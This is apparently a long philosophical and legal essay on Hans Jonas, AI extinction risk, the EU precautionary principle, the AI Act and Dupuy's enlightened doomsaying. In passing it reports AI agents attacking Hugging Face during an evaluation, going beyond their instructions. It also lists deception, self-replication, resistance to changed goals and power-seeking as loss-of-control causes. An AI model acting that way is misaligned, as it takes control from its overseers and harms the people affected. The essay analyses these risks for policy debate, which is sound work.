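Jonas had worked out his view of purpose in a 1953 essay against cybernetics, where he denied that a homing torpedo has a purpose of its own. The torpedo senses its target and steers towards it, but a hunting animal also needs something, and that need connects its seeing to its running.

The need comes from metabolism, because a living body must constantly replace its own material or die. A torpedo, by contrast, can lie switched off in storage for ten years and still be a torpedo. Jonas concluded that only a being that must act to keep existing has anything to gain or lose, and therefore that only such a being has purposes.

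If Jonas is right, no present AI system has a purpose, however well it plans. A defender of the alignment argument can accept this and keep the argument, because a torpedo that circles back will sink the submarine that fired it whether or not anything matters to the torpedo. Jonas thought that staying alive is an animal's first aim and that its other aims grow out of it. A machine could instead protect itself only to reach its target.

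Jonas's distinction matters more to the question of what would be lost if machines replaced people. Some technologists regard intelligent machines as worthy successors to humanity. On Jonas's view, a planet of machines that steered efficiently towards their targets would contain no purposes, and nobody there could be responsible for anything, so replacing people with such machines would be as bad as leaving the planet empty. His view also implies that the makers remain responsible for what their machines do, because a system with nothing at stake cannot answer for its actions.

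Some researchers have used his criterion as a guide to design. In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke drew on Jonas to argue that a robot will have no perspective of its own unless, like an organism, it produces and maintains itself. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio made a related proposal to build soft, vulnerable robots that would have to regulate their own condition. If such a machine met Jonas's criterion, it would be harder to control, because survival would be its first concern and not just a means to another goal.

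### A worked example

Suppose that humanity will last for 1,000 generations, counting the present one, unless a project causes its immediate extinction. If the project goes ahead, the risk of that is 1 per cent. If each generation's welfare is worth one unit, the whole future is worth 1,000 units and immediate extinction is worth nothing.

If the project doubles only the present generation's welfare, success adds one unit. The project's expected value is then 0.99 × 1,001, or about 991 units. This is less than 1,000, so a person who maximises expected value will refuse it. If the project makes every generation 10 per cent better off, its expected value is 0.99 × 1,100, or 1,089 units, and the same person will go ahead.

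Jonas would refuse both times, because people would be staking humanity on an improvement. Bostrom would refuse too. In his 2002 paper he proposed a rule of thumb, to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Refraining gives a 100 per cent probability of an okay outcome and the project gives 99 per cent, so the rule favours refraining however much the survivors would benefit.

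Now suppose that refraining carries a 5 per cent risk and acting carries 3 per cent. The project might be a defence against engineered diseases, one that could itself go wrong. Even with no other benefit, acting has an expected value of 970 units, against 950 for refraining, and a 97 per cent chance of an okay outcome, against 95 per cent. Jonas's ban alone cannot settle the choice, since both options put humanity at stake. If the exception is extended to humanity, he can approve the project, because its purpose is to avert the worst evil.

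| Project | Expected value | Jonas | Bostrom's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, doubles present welfare; refraining is safe | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1% risk, every generation 10% better off; refraining is safe | Go ahead | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3% risk, no other benefit; refraining carries 5% | Go ahead | Go ahead, under the exception | Go ahead |

If a project made every generation 10 per cent better off but raised the risk of losing the entire future from 3 to 5 per cent, it would still have the higher expected value. For a future worth 1,000 units without the project, the expected value would be 1,045 units with it and 970 without it, yet Jonas and Bostrom would both reject the project.

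Jonas and Bostrom disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom includes permanent stagnation, so he could regard giving up a powerful technology forever as a disaster in itself. Jonas would see it only as doing without a greater good. He also held that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness, while someone who maximised expected welfare would then have a reason to welcome extinction.

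AI developers often argue, much as in the third row, that if a careful company holds back, a careless one will build the system anyway, so it is safer for the careful company to go first. Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy, so the comparison should include a third option, an agreement that binds both companies. If that agreement carried a risk of only 1 per cent, the careful company's 3 per cent risk would no longer be necessary. But nobody knows the real figures to within a few percentage points, and supporters of each option can produce a frightening forecast about the others, so Jonas's advice to prefer the bad forecast does not settle which option to choose.

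### Jonas in defence of Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the first people to work on alignment. He did not sign the open letter of March 2023 because he thought the letter's proposed six-month pause was far too short. In *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Governments would enforce it by tracking sales of specialised chips and, if necessary, bombing data centres that broke the ban. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die.

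In *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, the Brazilian philosopher Henriques (2025) uses Jonas to argue that Yudkowsky is right. Henriques says he is not competent to judge the technical claims, so he compares what happens if each side is wrong. If the critics of AI are right and nobody stops, everyone dies and future generations never exist. If the enthusiasts are right and governments impose a halt anyway, the world loses only some technological progress and commercial competition. Because the first outcome is so much worse, he concludes that the mere possibility of extinction is enough to justify a halt.

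Yudkowsky hardly needs Jonas's argument to justify a halt. He thinks extinction is the most likely result, and if it is, expected-value calculations will nearly always favour stopping too. Jonas's argument matters for someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and expects great benefits. Henriques therefore gives a much broader justification for a halt than Yudkowsky did, but one that is easier to attack.

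Henriques's argument is weak because it assumes that a halt would do almost no harm. A halt could delay treatments for people who are dying now, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Henriques mentions the air strikes but does not count them among the harms. A better argument based on Jonas would also include an estimate of the halt's dangers, and use it to judge which course is more likely to avert the worst outcome.

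Henriques finds Yudkowsky's reasoning very close to Jonas's, partly because both appeal to what people owe their children. He does not show that Yudkowsky had read Jonas, so he establishes only a resemblance. Henriques also doubted that anyone could slow the development of AI, given the competition between companies and states. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are weak evidence against this, because they were short, voluntary and limited to one company.

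### Paralysis by mere possibility

Critics, including the philosopher Gérard Lebrun, have called Jonas a technophobe. According to Henriques, an essay by Lebrun established this reputation in Brazil. The serious version of the criticism is that almost any new technology could conceivably contribute to the end of humanity, so a rule based on mere possibility would forbid them all. It would also forbid going without them, since lacking a technology could be fatal too.

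Jonas's defenders answer that he wanted responsible development and accepted ordinary risks, even large ones, as long as they didn't put everything at stake. That narrows the ban a good deal, but Jonas never set a threshold for how strong the evidence of a total risk must be before the ban applies. In 1979 he admitted that all quantitative forecasts in ecology were still uncertain, but he wanted people to act on them anyway.

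A case from the Manhattan Project suggests that a workable reading of Jonas's rule is as a demand for investigation, with the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. His colleagues did the calculations and became convinced that it would not. Under Jonas's rule, they would have had to stop until they had checked, but could then have continued as far as that danger was concerned. This reading is close to the precautionary principle. Dinneen says that Jonas is generally thought to have laid the principle's theoretical foundation, although he never used the term.

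AI is a harder case than the atmosphere because no comparable calculation exists. If developers must first prove that a superhuman system is safe, and nobody knows how, the demand amounts to a ban until someone learns how. Yudkowsky would accept such a ban. Someone who thinks researchers learn about safety mainly by building and testing systems would answer that the ban prolongs the ignorance.

### Sympathy for authoritarian rule

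The book's most troubling ideas are in its political chapters. Jonas doubted that people in rich democracies would voluntarily consume less. He thought communist states might be better at inspiring sacrifice, and he considered whether an ecological emergency might require "a well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". He even considered letting leaders deceive the public for its own good, as Plato had proposed with his "noble lie".

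Kerry Whiteside, a political scientist, argues that Jonas's reasoning leads to authoritarian politics. In Whiteside's view, if only experts can understand the danger and the public will not restrain itself, someone has to force it to. Dinneen replies that the passages about tyranny are an exercise in the heuristics of fear, in which Jonas describes a future dictatorship so that readers will cut back voluntarily before one becomes necessary. Dinneen adds that Jonas examined the failings of actual communist states and hoped that the grim truth might inspire people without any lie.

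This reading explains much of the text, but the threat remains. Jonas wrote that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and a warning about compulsion works only if its author would accept compulsion in the end. Coronel Tarancón makes the more democratic argument that people who accept a realistic scientific picture of the catastrophe will tolerate strict measures as the lesser evil. This would remove the need for deception, but it depends on the public trusting the scientists.

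The better objection to the tyranny is practical. Jonas requires it to be well informed, but dictatorships tend to punish people who report bad news. From the 1960s Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, and most of the sea eventually dried up. The Soviet state also kept a major 1957 nuclear accident in the Urals secret for decades. Hiding disasters prevents a government from learning from them and prevents citizens from pressing it to do so.

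A worldwide halt to advanced AI would raise the same problem, since someone would have to monitor chips and data centres. Such coercion does not have to mean tyranny. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, international inspectors visit private chemical plants in democracies, and the owners have to let them in. But the convention banned weapons that few governments still wanted, while companies and states expect AI to make them richer and more powerful.

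## The precautionary principle in European law, from chemicals to the AI Act

Jonas addressed his imperative to governments, and European law contains a rule that looks very similar, the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against grave or irreversible harm. Some scholars think the two are connected. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) examines a claim from the preface to a large English collection on Jonas that Jonas formulated the principle himself.

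### The case for Jonas as founder

The dates are against it.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | A West German clean-air law requires factory operators to take precautions against harmful emissions |
| 1976 | The West German government calls for action on pollution without waiting for exact scientific forecasts |
| 1979 | Jonas publishes *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German |
| 1982 | The UN General Assembly adopts the World Charter for Nature, the first international text to recognise the principle |
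| 1992 | The Maastricht Treaty makes precaution a basis of European environmental policy, and the Rio Declaration gives the principle its best-known wording |
| 1995 | France's Barnier Law brings it into French environmental law |
| 2000 | The European Commission explains how it will apply the principle |
| 2005 | France adds its Environment Charter to the constitution |

German officials were already working with the idea in the early 1970s, and a statute required precaution from factory owners five years before Jonas's book came out. He had published his imperative in English in 1973, in a lecture to scholars of religion, but that lecture is unlikely to have influenced rules on chimney emissions. German lawyers called the principle *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from a word for making provision in advance. Jonas, as Guillaume points out, wrote instead of *Vorsicht*, ordinary caution.

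The dates are consistent with a smaller claim, that Jonas influenced later versions of the principle. *Science, risques et principe de précaution* (2021), an opinion from COMETS, the ethics committee of the French national research centre CNRS, states that his thought nourished the principle, citing only his book in support. It dates the principle's birth to a quarter of a century before 2021, roughly when the idea entered French law. That would put Jonas first, but the opinion later describes the German policy of 1976, which predates his book. COMETS does not read these philosophers closely. It takes "Promethean shame" to be Anders's term for the dangers of technology, when he meant people's shame at not having been manufactured.

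Legislators' own texts would be better evidence of whether philosophy influenced the law. Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet's *Rapport sur le projet de loi constitutionnelle (n° 992)* (2004) presented the Environment Charter to the National Assembly. Its opening pages quote Paul Valéry, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the sociologist Edgar Morin, and through Morin the same line of Hölderlin about danger and rescue that Heidegger had used. She uses the line to complain that the law was lagging behind the threat. When she explains the conditions for precaution, she relies on statutes, court decisions and expert witnesses. The preamble to the Assemblée nationale's *Charte de l'environnement* (2005) is closer to Jonas, since it declares that the future and the very existence of humanity are inseparable from its natural surroundings. But this is only a resemblance, and many environmentalists had already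 said the same thing.

Some of those who most readily credit Jonas with influence disapprove of its effects. Sauvons le climat, a French association, distinguishes an original precautionary principle that gave priority to research from a later "precautionism" that demands bans. It traces precautionism to the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s and blames Jonas for turning it towards fear of an apocalypse. If so, Jonas influenced public attitudes, which is harder to document than influence on a statute.

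In *Le principe de précaution et ses critiques*, Larrère finds two of Jonas's ideas at the philosophical roots of the precautionary principle. One is that people need ethical control over their technical control of nature, and the other is that they should reckon with the worst case. In her view, others took up these ideas separately and changed both deeply. The demand for ethical control became a demand that citizens have a say in technological choices, while Dupuy took up the idea of catastrophe.

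This evidence shows only that Jonas was cited. Documenting an effect on the law would require a draft or a judgment that depends on his argument, and the German statute shows that lawyers could arrive at precaution without him.

### From suspicion to ban

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out how officials should apply the principle. They begin by identifying a possible harm and getting as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. The principle applies if the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine how large the risk is. A minority scientific view may be enough if its supporters are credible. Whether to act is then a political decision about how much risk society will accept. Officials may decide to do nothing, fund research or warn the public.

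Any measure they take must be proportional to the level of protection they have chosen, and it must not aim at zero risk. They have to compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, over the short and long term, though health counts for more than money. They may impose a total ban if nothing else would work. They also have to review the measure as research advances. The Commission sets no fixed date for this review, so a provisional measure can last for decades if the science stays unclear.

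A French case shows the steps in order. In 1998 the minister of agriculture suspended the use of Gaucho, an insecticide for coating sunflower seeds, in three departments because it was suspected of killing bees. Early in 1999 he extended the suspension to the whole country. The manufacturer went to court, and in December the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, found no manifest error in the decision, as Kosciusko-Morizet recounts. Nobody had yet proved the harm, but later research strengthened the suspicion, and in 2018 the European Union banned all outdoor use of the active ingredient.

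The burden of proof is the most disputed part of the precautionary principle. Usually someone who thinks a product is dangerous has to prove it. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions, because their makers need approval before selling them. In other cases officials may require the producer to prove safety, but only case by case. edie's *EC defends precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use* reported in 2000 that the American Chamber of Commerce in Brussels welcomed the Commission's text, but that the limit on shifting the burden caused anger. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), most experts think the principle by itself requires neither bans nor a reversed burden of proof.

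The 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, went further. Until then, companies could keep selling about 100,000 substances that were on the market before 1981, and authorities had to find evidence of harm. REACH requires companies to register the substances they make or import in quantity and to supply safety data, under the rule "no data, no market". Article 1 states that the precautionary principle underpins the regulation.

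France's Environment Charter is narrower. Its Article 5 binds only public authorities and covers only environmental damage, so a risk to human health alone falls outside it. The damage must also be both grave and irreversible, whereas the Rio Declaration's wording is "serious or irreversible". Several expert witnesses asked for "or", but Kosciusko-Morizet kept "and", largely because so many people were nervous about putting precaution in the constitution at all. They remained nervous, and Gélard (2014) reported to the Senate in favour of an amendment clarifying that precaution is also a principle of innovation.

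### The distance from Jonas's ban

Jonas thought that a merely possible catastrophe was enough to forbid a gamble with humanity. European judges have rejected that standard. In 2002, the Court of First Instance dismissed Pfizer's challenge to a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, but held that officials may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". Officials must have some scientific reason to suspect a danger, though they need not prove it.

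The two rules also differ over trade-offs. Jonas would not accept even a small risk to the whole of humanity for any benefit, however large, whereas the Commission requires officials to weigh benefits every time. The precautionary principle is therefore much weaker than his rule, but it covers far more, including threats to French bees, which would not have triggered Jonas's ban.

Guillaume adds that under the precautionary principle, officials treat ignorance as temporary and adjust their measures when better data arrive, whereas Jonas thought that the effects of modern technology would always exceed our ability to predict them, and that fear and imagination had to make up for the missing knowledge. Guillaume regards the legal principle as too weak for this reason, and even as a subtle form of the mastery over nature that Jonas criticised. A Brazilian article, *A heurística do medo, muito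 além da precaução*, similarly argues that adopting the principle would not meet Jonas's concerns. Both are sympathetic to Jonas, which makes their arguments good evidence against the claim that he founded the principle.

French policy advice took almost the opposite line from Jonas's ban. In their 1999 report to the prime minister on the precautionary principle, Philippe Kourilsky and Geneviève Viney proposed replacing the proverb that tells people to abstain when in doubt with the advice to do everything to act for the best (Turpin 2000, *Le principe de précaution*). Godard and Lagadec (2003), in *Crises et précaution*, likewise contrast an "apocalyptic" approach, for which Jonas is the model, with a proportional one.

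### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action. If regulators must block anything that might cause grave harm until someone proves it safe, they must block a new drug that might have a fatal side effect. But blocking the drug might kill patients it would have saved, so the same rule also forbids blocking it. The rule seems to give guidance only because people notice one danger, usually the newer or more vivid one, and forget the other.

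Germany's retreat from nuclear power illustrates his point. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel shut the oldest reactors and asked an ethics commission for advice. The commission recommended ending nuclear power within about a decade. It argued, much as Jonas had, that people may reasonably judge a danger by how bad the catastrophe could be, without multiplying that by its probability. But power companies replaced much of the lost electricity by burning coal, and a team of American economists later estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The commission could have counted these predictable, undramatic deaths under its method only if its members had treated coal as a danger too.

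The Commission's version of the principle avoids the contradiction because officials must examine the costs of acting as well as those of not acting. This is nearly ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as Sunstein's supporters can reply, but the principle also lets regulators act before the science is settled. Without it, a manufacturer could demand that they wait, as the makers of Gaucho had a strong incentive to do.

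Another reply is to keep the strong rule but limit it to catastrophic and irreversible harm. Sunstein himself accepts a version of this when nobody can estimate the probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed stricter conditions in 2006. He argued that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about the gains they would give up, the other options could lead to something unacceptable, and the dangers are realistic.

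AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Nobody has reliable probabilities for a loss of control, and extinction is unacceptable. But people who expect AI to cure diseases care a great deal about the gains. If they also think AI could prevent an engineered pandemic, refusing to build it has a catastrophic worst case as well, and Sunstein's objection fully applies again. The limited rule therefore works only when the risk of catastrophe comes mainly from one of the options. Dupuy's own objections to precaution start from how hard it is to believe in a disaster, not from the downsides of preventing one.

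Opponents of precaution can also make the error of reasoning from the worst case. Critics of the French Charter accused the principle's supporters of this, but Godard (2004), in *Le principe de précaution doit-il être interdit de Charte de l'environnement*, found that the critics themselves mostly warned of the extreme abuses the principle might lead to.

### The expert group of 2019

The European Union's work on AI began with ethics. In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society, who published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines, which have no legal force, list seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, concern for society and accountability.

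The experts disagreed about long-term concerns. A draft of December 2018 had a section on them, with a note that this part of the text was still controversial within the group. The final version kept a short passage on the need to assess such concerns regularly, because they are very uncertain but could have a very high impact. This reasoning is precautionary, but regular assessment is the only measure it leads to. A footnote mentions superintelligence, artificial consciousness and artificial general intelligence (a system that can do most of what people can) as examples that some people give of such concerns and many others find unrealistic.

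Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, described a related dispute in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He had helped to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand and control. According to him, industry members resisted, and the group replaced the red lines with "critical concerns". He called the result ethics washing. His account may be one-sided because he lost the argument, but the published text does use the term "concerns" and contains no prohibitions. In a second report, two months later, the group did recommend a precautionary approach to AI applications with unacceptable risks.

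### Graded risks in the AI Act

The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the Union adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, including social scoring and systems that read emotions at work or in school. It classes others as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams, assesses borrowers or controls a safety part in a machine. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Chatbots and image generators are subject to disclosure rules, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act sets no special rules for most other software, such as spam filters.

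Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come from European law on toys, lifts and medical devices. The maker checks the product against technical standards, declares that it conforms and puts the CE mark on it. For most high-risk uses, the maker does this without an outside assessor. The Act's bans are stricter, but they do not depend on scientific uncertainty. Legislators prohibited social scoring because they thought it wrong, much as the law prohibits fraud.

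The Act's rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company may argue that its model is an exception. Unless it succeeds, it has to test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

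This reverses the order of the 2000 communication, in which a scientific evaluation comes first and may lead to a measure. Under the Act, the amount of computing used to train a model triggers the evaluation, which is itself the measure. Legislators could justify this because nobody yet knew how to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one in advance, but they could measure computing power. The trigger is crude, since it can miss dangerous models and include harmless ones. But it makes companies investigate before anyone has shown harm, as precaution requires.

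### How extinction language reached Brussels

In May 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence warning from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That September, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, read it out in full to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* and attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. She then proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel, as ANSA (2023) reported, and minimum global standards for safe and ethical use, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission president says Europe should lead efforts towards AI global framework*.

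This documented quotation came from American AI safety circles. EU institutions had used their own language of precaution for three decades, but the word "extinction" came from a statement signed by technology executives. There is less evidence that the speech changed the law. The Parliament had already voted in June for rules on the models behind chatbots, and campaigners had been asking for rules on general-purpose AI since 2021. The preamble to the final Act does mention problems of control and of alignment with human intent, as well as models that copy themselves. It credits "international approaches" with identifying these risks.

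Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think extinction scenarios have more influence on policy than they deserve. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, often about machines becoming conscious. They want regulators to look instead at how companies build AI into society and who holds power over it. Their evidence that these scenarios have influenced Europe includes von der Leyen's speech and the 2024 appointment of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement, to chair a group working on the code of practice for general-purpose models.

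Their complaint resembles the judges' ban on mere conjecture, and it fits papers about conscious machines better than it fits loss of control itself. They collected their papers in September 2024, almost two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack came nowhere near causing human extinction, but it gives regulators a scientific reason to suspect that capable systems may go beyond their instructions.

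### Loss of control in the code of practice

The code appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. The safety chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication, resistance to changed goals and the pursuit of power among the possible causes. An official European document thus restates the alignment argument's third premise, that gaining resources and resisting correction help achieve most goals.

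A signatory to the code must write down in advance how much of each risk it will accept, with a margin for error. It then estimates the risk and may continue developing or selling the model only if the risk is acceptable. The code's preamble also recognises the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that no one can yet assess fully from the available data. The principle had been part of European policy since the Maastricht Treaty, which is enough to explain its inclusion without the influence of philosophers.

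The code's weak point is that each company sets its own level of acceptable risk. Suppose a developer puts the chance of losing control of its next model at 1 per cent, expects great medical benefits and declares the risk acceptable. Jonas would forbid the model. The code sets no numerical limit that would rule it out, though the Commission could disagree with the developer's judgment. Signing is also voluntary. Meta refused the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Both still have to obey the Act, but must show compliance in some other way.

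### Precaution or product safety

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

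These powers are considerable, but they mostly apply after a company has decided to sell. A drug company needs permission before it markets a medicine, whereas an AI company only has to notify the Commission that its model has crossed the computing threshold. The Act also exempts research and testing on models that have not yet reached the market. The code partly makes up for this, because signatories agree to assess risks during development. Such assessments matter because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, not while a customer was using them.

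The AI Act is therefore mainly a product safety law, with a precautionary part for the largest models. Even that part resembles ordinary registration under REACH, where companies also assess the safety of their own substances and may sell them after registering. But REACH requires companies to get permission to use the substances on a list of especially dangerous ones. The Act requires no such permission for any general-purpose model, and both laws are much less strict than Jonas's ban.

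The delay of the high-risk rules in 2026 supports this reading. They were due to start applying that August, but a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The same package added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which take effect in December 2026. The Commission had argued for the delay on the ground that the technical standards were not ready. This is a sensible reason to delay a product safety law, since manufacturers cannot test products against unfinished standards, but missing knowledge would be a poor reason to delay a law based on the precautionary principle.

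## Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks that people often know a disaster is coming and do nothing because they do not believe it. European regulators, by contrast, treat missing knowledge as the main obstacle to dealing with a new danger, so they take provisional measures and pay for research. Dupuy's remedy, enlightened doomsaying, is to treat the future catastrophe as fixed and real, so that people will act to prevent it. He set it out in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) and summarised it in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, presented at a Stanford conference in 2005.

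Dupuy starts from a difficulty in Jonas's ethics of responsibility. The effects of modern technology are so large that people have a duty to foresee them, but they are too complex for anyone to foresee, and people cannot have a duty to do the impossible. Dupuy's solution is to give up the ordinary idea of time, in which people don't fear the future because it is not yet real.

### Objections to precaution

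Dupuy quotes a definition of the precautionary principle that calls for "effective and proportionate" measures at an acceptable economic cost, and attributes it to the Maastricht Treaty. The treaty names the principle but does not define it. The definition comes from France's Barnier Law of 1995, so he is criticizing the French version, along with the report that Kourilsky and Viney wrote for the prime minister.

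That report reserved prevention for known risks and precaution for potential ones. In 1921 the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight made a similar distinction between risk, where people can calculate probabilities from past frequencies, and uncertainty, where they cannot. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as if they had assigned a probability to every event, even without data. Many economists then stopped making this distinction, and Dupuy complains that precaution has become little more than a grand name for cost-benefit analysis.

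Dupuy thinks officials who apply the precautionary principle misunderstand the kind of uncertainty they face. Research can fill a gap in knowledge, but some uncertainty belongs to the situation itself. An ecosystem can absorb damage for decades and then change abruptly, with warning signs that appear too late. In technical systems, feedback can magnify a small early event until the result seems inevitable. And nobody can predict an event that depends on what people will learn later. If analysts could prove that the stock market would crash next month, investors would sell today and the market would crash immediately.

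Probabilities are still useful despite these limits. A fisheries official who doesn't know at what point a cod stock will collapse can still judge that a catch of 50,000 tonnes is more dangerous than one of 20,000. Dupuy calls cost-benefit analysis useless far from such a threshold and meaningless close to it, but an official who can't tell how close the threshold is needs a rough estimate to decide anything.

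Dupuy also objects that the principle leaves out moral luck, the idea that moral judgment of an act can depend on how it happens to turn out. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, betting on black is right even if a white ball is drawn. Moral judgment seems to work differently, since people judge a drunk driver who skids over a pedestrian crossing far more harshly if he kills a child than if the crossing is empty, although he drove the same way. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family for Tahiti, and argued that only his later success or failure could show whether he was justified. Dupuy thinks humanity's choice of technological development is a gamble of this kind.

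Many philosophers deny that luck can change what someone deserves, and hold that both drivers are equally guilty. Even if Dupuy is right, moral luck is about how we judge a choice afterwards, and is little help in making it. He does conclude from it that we should make sure our descendants never have to say "too late", but Jonas had already said something close to this.

The objection that matters most to Dupuy is about belief. Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible, and that when it came he was struck by how easily it had become real. Dupuy thinks people generally find a catastrophe incredible beforehand and normal soon afterwards. His view draws partly on Anders's idea of apocalypse blindness, but he blames how people think about time more than the limits of their imagination.

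Dupuy also cites an English researcher's finding that communities seem to recognise a danger only as far as they think solutions exist. The 1987 agreement between governments to cut the chemicals destroying the ozone layer fits this quite well, since manufacturers already expected to be able to sell substitutes. But if the finding is right, it counts against Dupuy's remedy, because people who lack a solution may need one more than they need to find the disaster more believable.

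His objections are also in some tension with each other. He says that the uncertainty is too deep for research to remove, but also that there is hardly any uncertainty and that it serves as an alibi. Both can be true if he is sure that a disaster will come but not when or how. In *Crisis and the Sacred*, Dupuy (2013) takes this view of the financial crisis, which he thinks was obviously coming although nobody could have foreseen how it would start. But a forecast of disaster with no date or description is very hard to refute.

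His more specific forecasts have a mixed record. In 2005 he was certain that cheap fossil fuels would soon run out. American companies have since greatly increased oil production by drilling in shale, and solar panels have become one of the cheapest sources of electricity. His warning about the climate has held up much better. He also reported that the astronomer Martin Rees gave humankind no better than an even chance of surviving the century, but Rees had written about the survival of present civilisation, which could collapse without humankind dying out.

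### Occurring time and projected time

Dupuy calls the ordinary picture of time "occurring time". It has the shape of a decision tree, in which each choice opens some branches and closes others. Suppose an engineer warns villagers that the cracked dam above them will flood the village if they do nothing. If they repair it, the flood never comes, but it remains true that it could have come. The engineer's warning was conditional, so it was not strictly a prediction.

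In projected time, the future is fixed, and an event that never happens was never possible. People foresee the future and react to it, and their reaction produces the future they foresaw, so the past and the future determine each other. A forecaster therefore has to find a fixed point, a forecast that remains true after everybody has heard it and reacted.

A traffic forecast illustrates the calculation. Suppose the radio predicts that x per cent of drivers will take the bridge, and some drivers avoid it because of the forecast, so that only 80 − 0.6x per cent take it. A forecast of 80 per cent would be wrong, because only 32 per cent would then cross. Only a forecast of 50 per cent would come true, since 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50.

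Dupuy's favourite real example is postwar French economic planning under Pierre Massé. The planners consulted industry and the unions, then published a picture of the economy's future that was attractive and credible enough for people to invest in. The picture came true if enough firms acted on it.

The idea that whatever never happens is impossible goes back to the Greek logician Diodorus. Stanford University's *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, a summary of his research, gives three axioms that he considers incompatible: the past is fixed, the possible cannot lead to the impossible, and the future is open. Most people would accept all three. Dupuy denies that a fixed future takes away free will. He argues that a person could have acted differently, but then both the future and everyone's earlier expectations of it would have been different.

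Dupuy illustrates the attitude he recommends with a story by Anders. Noah, tired of warning people who will not listen, puts on mourning clothes and grieves in public for people who are still alive. When they ask who has died, he tells them that they have, in tomorrow's flood. He persuades a carpenter by speaking as if the flood had already happened, and that evening the carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that what Noah said may become false.

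### The prophecy that defeats itself

The carpenter's offer also reveals the paradox. If people believe the prophecy and prevent the flood, the prophecy was false, and in projected time the flood was never possible. Dupuy compares the prophet to a judge who kills people for crimes they are going to commit, and so ensures that they never commit them. An attractive future can be a fixed point because belief in it helps bring it about, but a preventable catastrophe cannot be a fixed point because belief in it leads people to stop it.

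Dupuy models his solution on nuclear deterrence, in which each side threatens to destroy the other if attacked. A familiar objection is that a country that has already lost its cities gains nothing by retaliating, so its enemy may not believe the threat. Deterrence also faces a difficulty in projected time, where an event that never happens is impossible. If deterrence worked perfectly, nuclear war would be impossible and so could not frighten anyone.

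Dupuy therefore keeps the catastrophe in the future as an accident. His revised rule is to present a future repulsive and credible enough to make people block it, "barring an accident". He gives the accident a small probability, ε (epsilon), and argues that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε only because it fails with probability ε. If ε were zero, there would be nothing in the future to fear and deterrence would fail. In his account, the accident is part of the future, but that future is partly indeterminate. If the accident were merely something that could happen, the future would branch again. He compares the indeterminate future to a quantum superposition, in which a particle is in a combination of two states.

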